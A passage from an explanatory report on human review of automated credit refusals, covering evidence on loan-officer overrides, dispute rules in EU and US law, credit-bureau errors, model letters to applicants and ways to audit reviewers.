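| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' changes raised the average profit by about 9% but reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. Most of the difference in profit came from the amount lent. Part of the officers' success may therefore reflect a willingness to lend more in a year when nearly everyone repaid, rather than better judgement of who would repay.

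The study cannot show whether overrides predict repayment better than the model, because too few borrowers failed to repay their loans. It also leaves out everyone the company refused, because Chinese privacy law does not allow the company to keep their data. According to the company, officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the model would accept, but sometimes approve one whom it would refuse. Without the refused applications, nobody can calculate how often they do so.

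Officers added more profit when their notes contained information the model lacked, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when they worked at the busiest hours or close to a national holiday. They also did worse with borrowers who had loans elsewhere, whose finances were more complicated. One officer told the researchers that officers have better judgement than the model.

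Earlier studies summarised by Chen and colleagues fit this pattern. Liu found in 2022 that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at another Chinese lender, partly because the officers used fewer of the available figures and gave too much weight to striking ones. Jansen and colleagues found a similar result for car loans in 2025. In 2020, however, Costello and colleagues reported a field experiment with companies that let business customers pay later. Half of the people deciding on this credit had more freedom to depart from a computer's recommendation, and credit risk fell further in that half. This study comes closest to showing that overrides can improve repayment, although its customers were businesses, not consumers.

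Officers seem to help most when they find out something new, such as that a default belongs to someone else, and least when they reconsider figures that the model has already processed. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, likewise concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. It also found that several people in a bank intervene at different stages, whereas most experiments test one person alone with a screen.

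Chen and colleagues found that officers added less profit when they asked borrowers for figures that the model already had, which the researchers treated as a sign of algorithm aversion. A reviewer who asks for a bank statement to check the 85% credit use is doing much the same thing. The finding may not count against tracing data, though, because the study's data do not separate officers who ask out of general distrust from those who check an entry that the applicant disputes. The profit measure also captures little of the benefit of reversing a wrong refusal. When the model would have refused an applicant, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to another borrower at the average rate, which does not help the applicant who was wrongly refused.

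### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A lender can try to make its reviewers more careful in several ways, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | The most accurate of the conditions that Green and Chen compared |
| Showing source records | None of the studies above tested it |
| Requiring written reasons | Chen and colleagues found that more informative notes went with higher profits, but all officers had to write notes |
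| Allowing more time | No direct test, though officers did worse when busy |
| Explaining the model | Belton and colleagues found a small benefit for wrong data and harm for poor rules |
| Telling people the outcomes | No reliable improvement in Green and Chen's experiment |
| Judging officers by how their loans turn out | Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the harm from personal ties and sales targets, but increased the harm from fatigue and algorithm aversion |

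Having the reviewer judge the application before seeing the score has the best support, though the evidence comes only from laypeople. This is harder to arrange in a review, because the reviewer already knows that the lender refused the applicant. The lender can still hide the score and its explanation until the reviewer has written down his own view. This would not have been enough in the invented case, because the other woman's phone bill would still have been in the file he judged.

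Writing down reasons may have helped the Chinese officers think, or the officers may have written more when they had learned something useful. A lender could test this by requiring detailed notes from a random half of its reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend that lenders give staff a way to justify overrides, guidance on when to make them, and data on their own performance, but they did not test these measures. Lenders should ask for reasons whether a reviewer upholds or reverses a refusal, because asking only about reversals makes upholding the easier choice.

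The evidence on time is also indirect. The busiest hours may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as who applies. Still, the Chinese officers had about half an hour with each applicant, while an employee who confirms 200 refusals a day has about two minutes. That difference probably affects how many false records reviewers find.

None of these studies tested whether access to source records helps reviewers catch errors, though other studies may have. The FCA experiment came closest, because some participants saw where each item came from. Of those who saw only the items used, 94% challenged the wrong data, compared with 95% of those who also saw sources and averages. But the source given for the debt was just "credit reporting agencies", and participants could not look up the entry or ask who had reported it.

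The case for showing reviewers the source records therefore rests on logic, not measurements. A reviewer with the contract on his desk could still fail to compare the dates of birth.

A lender could test with its own staff whether seeing the original documents helps reviewers notice errors. It would take old refusals, plant false records in some of them, and give a random half of the reviewers the original contracts and bank statements. It would then count how many wrong and how many sound refusals each group reversed, and measure how long the reviews took. Both counts matter because the extra documents might also lead reviewers to reverse sound refusals on a hunch.

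## Deciding again, correcting the data and answering the applicant

In the invented example, the reviewer now has the phone contract, which shows another woman's date of birth, and the applicant's corrected score of 648. He still has to decide on the loan, have the phone bill removed from other companies' files and tell the applicant what he found.

### Hearing the applicant and making the decision

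| Step | In the invented case | What the reviewer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the applicant | She has never been a customer of the phone company | Each objection, and the figure it concerns |
| Settle the disputed records | The date of birth on the contract is not hers | The evidence, and who supplied it |
| Re-score if an input has changed | 648 instead of 560 | The model version, the old inputs and the new ones |
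| Decide | Approval | His reasons, including any for departing from the score |

The reviewer should talk to the applicant first because it can save him work. If the lender sends her the three input values in advance, she can say at once that she does not recognise the default, and perhaps that letters for a woman of the same name used to arrive at her old address. She may also mention something that no database contains, such as a new job.

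The reviewer has to judge both whether the refusal of 10 September was wrong and whether to lend now. Suppose the corrected score shows that the refusal was wrong, but the applicant lost her job in October. Under the Consumer Credit Directive (Council of the European Union, 2023, pre-publication text), a lender may grant a loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. The reviewer might then have to refuse her again for a new reason, and he should tell her that the old one was false.

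The reviewer also needs the power to override the score. Suppose the corrected score were 600, still 10 points short, but the applicant had 12,000 euros in savings, which the model does not use. The directive forbids lenders from relying only on credit history and lists financial assets among the information they may use. The reviewer could therefore approve the loan if the savings make repayment likely. He would need to see a bank statement, because the lender must verify such information, using independent documents where necessary.

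A reviewer's power to reverse a refusal is worth little if he needs his manager's signature to use it but not to uphold the refusal. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), treats its criteria for human involvement as relevant to reviews after an automated decision too. One of those criteria is real authority to overrule the software.

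Once a lender has approved a loan and concluded the contract with the consumer, it may not cancel the loan or worsen its terms because of a mistake in its assessment, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information.

### When nobody can confirm or refute a record

Suppose instead that the debt collector has lost the phone contract, or does not reply before the lender has to answer the applicant. The reviewer can score her file with and without the phone bill. If she passed both times, he could approve the loan without resolving the dispute. If she failed both times, he could refuse her for other reasons and tell her that winning the dispute would not have changed the result. Here she scores 560 with the bill and 648 without it, so the decision depends on whether the disputed bill is counted.

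He can at least work out how sure he needs to be. Say that 20% of people with a real default and 4% of people without one fail to repay, and that the lender accepts a risk of up to 10%. If q is the probability that the debt is hers, her risk is:

20% × q + 4% × (1 − q)

This stays below 10% as long as q is below 37.5%. The entry has no date of birth, the collector cannot produce a contract, and the applicant's account is consistent, so a reviewer could reasonably put q below that. If the collector had sent a contract with her date of birth and signature, her denial alone would hardly be enough. The collector's silence should not count against her, because she cannot control it.

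The directive also supports leaving the record out, since it requires lenders to use accurate information and to verify it appropriately. A lender might object that people will dispute genuine debts if a slow collector is all they need to get a loan, and some probably would. The lender can limit the damage by offering a smaller loan, and if the applicant knowingly lied about the debt, the rule against cancelling the loan does not protect her.

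Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a credit bureau has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or up to 45 if the consumer sends relevant information during that time. It must then delete or modify any item that it cannot verify. If the bureau confirms the item but the consumer still disputes it, she can add a statement, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary. A scoring model that takes only numerical inputs won't use this text, so a human reviewer may be the first person at the lender to read it.

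The GDPR has no such rule for when a check cannot settle whether contested data are accurate. Article 18 lets a person who contests her data demand a restriction while the company checks them. The company may then store the data but may not use them without her consent, except for a few purposes such as legal claims. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. If the check is inconclusive, the applicant has a good argument that the bureau should remove the entry, because companies must be able to show that their data are accurate, but she may have to make it to a regulator or a court.

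### From a letter to a two-digit code

Approving the loan does not change the bureau's file. If the applicant lived in the United States, she could dispute the phone bill with the bureau for free. Within five business days, the bureau would have to notify the debt collector and pass on all the relevant information she had sent. It would also have to consider that information itself.

Much of an applicant's account could get lost when she disputes an error, judging by what the CFPB found at Equifax. When a dispute came in by mail or phone, an agent chose a numeric code for it, and Equifax's procedures encouraged agents to use a few common ones. People who complained online had to pick from ready-made descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes. Equifax sometimes added a few words, but these could be cryptic or garbled.

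Suppose the applicant writes that a woman with the same name once lived in her building. The collector might receive a code for "not hers" and little else. An employee compares the name and old address on the form with the collector's own records, sees that they match and sends back the code for "accurate", although nobody has opened the contract. The collector also has no way to describe on the form what it checked.

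Sending documents did not always help. Equifax generally accepted a document as proof only if it showed the consumer's name, address and full account number, and in some cases features such as a letterhead. Someone who never had the account is unlikely to have such a document. For disputes submitted online, Equifax's agents did not review most documents.

Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, which explains the automation. If an employee spent half an hour on each, the work would occupy about 2,400 people full time. A bureau could reserve such manual reviews for cases where a person says the debt belongs to someone else, since comparing the two databases is least useful for those.

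In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million. That May, it withdrew guidance that included a 2022 circular on what makes an investigation reasonable and two older bulletins on furnishers' duties, but the duties themselves are in the statute.

The applicant could also complain to the collector directly. In circumstances defined by federal regulations, the U.S. Code requires a furnisher, such as a collector, to investigate the complaint and send any correction to every bureau that received the wrong information. But consumers can generally sue a furnisher over a poor investigation only if they filed the dispute with a bureau, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Furnishers’ Obligations for Consumer Credit Information*. The safer course is therefore to file with the bureau and send the collector a copy.

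Many people give up before they get a correction. Of the 84 people in the FTC's follow-up interviews who still considered an entry wrong, 42 planned to drop the matter, most often because they thought the error was unimportant or had lost interest.

### Telling everyone who received the data

In Europe, the applicant would ask the bureau to correct her file under Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which gives her a right to correction "without undue delay". Article 19 then requires the bureau to tell every company it shared the data with about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks, the bureau must also tell her which companies these are.

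American bureaus have to inform earlier recipients of a correction only if the consumer asks and names them. The right covers companies that received a report containing the item within the past six months, or two years if it was for employment purposes. A consumer who does not know about this right may fix her file but leave the old report with every lender that bought it.

Article 19 requires a company that corrects data to inform only those to which it passed the data. If the invented lender corrects its own copy of the phone bill, the article does not oblige it to tell the bureau about the mistake, because the bureau supplied the data to the lender. If the lender stays silent, the applicant gets her loan, but the next company that checks her credit sees the same default.

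A correction at the bureau may not be enough either, because the collector may have sent the entry to a second bureau. The reviewer should also send his findings to the collector, since it knows where it reported the debt. The applicant should request corrections herself, because the right to a correction is hers, not the lender's. A notice to another lender does not reopen an old refusal, so if two other lenders turned her down over the summer, she has to ask each of them for a review.

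The directive may help people discover such entries earlier. Member states must ensure that consumers are told within 30 days after arrears are registered against them in a credit database, and that they can use a complaint procedure. If the applicant has been mixed up with a namesake, however, the notice may go only to the namesake, who owes the money and already knows about the debt.

### How a deleted entry comes back

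Suppose the bureau deletes the phone bill but the collector leaves its own record unchanged. Next month, the collector sends the same name and old address, again without a date of birth, and the bureau's software may put the bill back in the applicant's file.

Bureaus try to keep deleted entries from returning. When Equifax deleted an entry after a dispute, it usually kept a hidden trace to block the same entry later. According to the CFPB, it sometimes erased the entry completely, which left nothing to compare with a new one. The block also worked only if certain details in the old and new entries matched or nearly matched. If a collector sold the debt, the buyer's entry could get through because it came from a different company. Some furnishers could also send files that overwrote earlier corrections.

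A consumer who noticed the returned entry had to dispute it again. Equifax had no code for a debt it had already deleted, so it did not tell the furnisher that her earlier dispute had succeeded. If she disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any further dispute was frivolous unless she supplied new information.

US law lets a credit bureau restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must then tell the consumer in writing within five business days. The FTC found that deleted entries rarely returned within a year, but a collector may sell a debt after that.

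The surest protection is to correct the collector's record. If the collector adds the other woman's date of birth, the bureau's software can use it to reject the match. The bureau should also record why it deleted the entry, and the invented lender can keep the collector's case number so that its software recognises the bill in a future report.

### Two answers to the applicant

A successful investigation can still end in a letter that is useless to the consumer. Equifax told some consumers in the same letter that it had verified the disputed information as accurate and that it had deleted the item. The letters did not show the entry before and after the change, so consumers had to work out what was different.

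The invented lender could answer its applicant like this:

> Thank you for contacting us. We have carefully reviewed your application and all relevant circumstances. Our assessment takes many factors into account, including information from external partners. We are pleased that we can now offer you the loan.

The decision is right, but the applicant does not learn that a bureau has a default on file for her. She therefore has no reason to ask for a correction, and the next lender may refuse her. The same letter could have upheld the refusal with only its last sentence changed.

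A better answer would be:

> On 10 September our software refused your loan application before any employee had seen it. Your score was 560, and we require 610. The score included an unpaid phone bill of 600 euros. A debt collector (name and address) reported it to a credit bureau (name and address), which put it in your file because your name and a former address matched. We have seen the contract. The date of birth on it is not yours, and the bill belongs to someone else. The bill lowered your score in two ways. Our model counted it as a default, and it raised your debts from 55% to 85% of your credit limits. Without it, the same version of the model gives you 648 points. Your income has not changed since September. Our reviewer (name) has therefore withdrawn the refusal and approved the loan. We have sent our findings to the bureau and the collector. The bureau told us on 18 November that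 it had deleted the entry. We do not know who else received it, but you can ask both companies. We suggest you keep this letter in case the entry returns.

This letter gives the applicant figures she can check against her own statements, without mentioning Shapley values or decision trees. It reveals nothing about the other woman except that her date of birth is different. If the corrected score had still been too low, the letter should have said so and given the remaining reasons.

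The lender should have sent some of this in September. If a lender rejects an application after consulting a credit database, the directive requires it to tell the consumer the result, the details of the database and the categories of data it took into account. That information would have led her to the bureau, though not necessarily to the collector.

### Should the answer justify the decision?

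The better letter contains more facts than calculations, and Górski argues that applicants need this kind of answer. He draws on philosophy's distinction between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the neurons that fired while she considered the case. Górski thinks that technical explanations of credit scores too often describe how the score was produced instead of justifying it.

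He compares a bank that uses a bureau's score to a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from the expert's opinion, but they are free to do so, and a judgment cannot just state that the expert has decided. Likewise, a bank should have to give its own reasons for refusing a loan, in a form that both the applicant and a supervisor can follow.

The refusal of 10 September is a good test of this proposal. Before anyone had traced the phone bill, the lender could have written that the applicant had an unpaid debt of 600 euros, that unpaid debts are a sign of risk, and that the directive forbids loans to people who are unlikely to repay. This argument is orderly, but its first statement is false. Unless someone checks the facts in it, a justification is therefore no better than a Shapley value at revealing a false record. It is easier to answer, however, because the applicant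 can reply that she does not owe the money, whereas she can hardly dispute that the default's share was −65 points.

Górski cites European guidelines that list what such an answer should cover, including the categories of data, why they are relevant and how the company used them. A lender could cover every item on that list while describing the data only as "payment history", without mentioning the phone bill, but the applicant needs the individual record.

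The comparison with a court is also imperfect. A judge applies rules to something that has already happened, while a lender predicts whether someone will repay. Sometimes the lender's only reason for refusing is that people with similar figures have often failed to repay. If lenders had to explain why such patterns exist, they could use few statistical models. A more modest standard would require the lender to show that its facts are right, that the factors it uses are lawful and relevant, and that it treats similar applicants alike. The invented lender did not meet the first of these requirements.

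Górski describes a justification as persuasive, so a well-written letter may lead people to accept a refusal that they should contest. In the FCA's experiment, participants who saw the lender's exact rule challenged a poor decision less often than those who did not. Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models can invent facts. A reviewer would have to check each stated fact against the source records before the lender sent the letter.

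Górski's legal argument relies on the directive's words "significance and effects on the decision", which go beyond the logic of the processing. These words leave room for his reading but do not mention a justification. His evidence that technical explanations fail comes partly from lawyers who found the output of explanation tools alien. His paper does not test whether borrowers would make better use of a justification, though this could be tested.

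### Auditing the reviews

Suppose a lender's reviewers handle 10,000 requests in a year and reverse 480 refusals. Assuming that every reversal was right, this could mean either of the following:

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals reversed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many errors | 800 (8%) | 480 | 60% |
| Reviewers miss none | 480 (4.8%) | 480 | 100% |

The lender can find out which is true by planting errors. It mixes 200 test files, each with a known error, into the reviewers' normal work. If they find 120, they catch 60%. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

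1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068, or about 7 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 53% and 67%, which rules out the second row. Dividing the 480 reversals by 0.6 gives an estimate of 800 wrong refusals, with a range of about 720 to 900. On that estimate, about 320 people asked for a review and were still wrongly refused.

This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the lender plants a default dated before the applicant's birth, almost every reviewer will notice it, and the lender will overestimate how well its reviewers find errors. It is better to copy errors from past cases, with invented names so that no real person is affected. Reviewers must also be able to ask for documents, so a colleague can play the collector and send the contract on request. A reviewer should get credit only for identifying the false record,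 because otherwise he could pass by reversing refusals on a hunch.

The lender can learn more by planting 50 errors of each of four kinds. If reviewers catch 120 of the 200, these might be 45 records about someone else, 35 false records, 25 outdated records and 15 wrong calculations. With only 50 files of each kind, the margins of error are wider, between about 8 and 14 percentage points, but the lender could still see from the differences that reviewers seldom recalculate inputs. Poor inferences are harder to test this way because people may reasonably disagree about the right decision.

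The assumption that every reversal was right matters a great deal. If reviewers also reverse 2% of sound refusals, about 190 of the 480 reversals were mistakes and only about 483 refusals were wrong. Reversing 60% of those 483 and 2% of the other 9,517 gives the 480 reversals. A second reviewer should therefore recheck a random sample of the reversals.

All these figures are for contested refusals. People who suspect an error are more likely to ask for a review, so the share of wrong decisions is probably lower among uncontested refusals. The lender would have to trace a random sample of those to find out.
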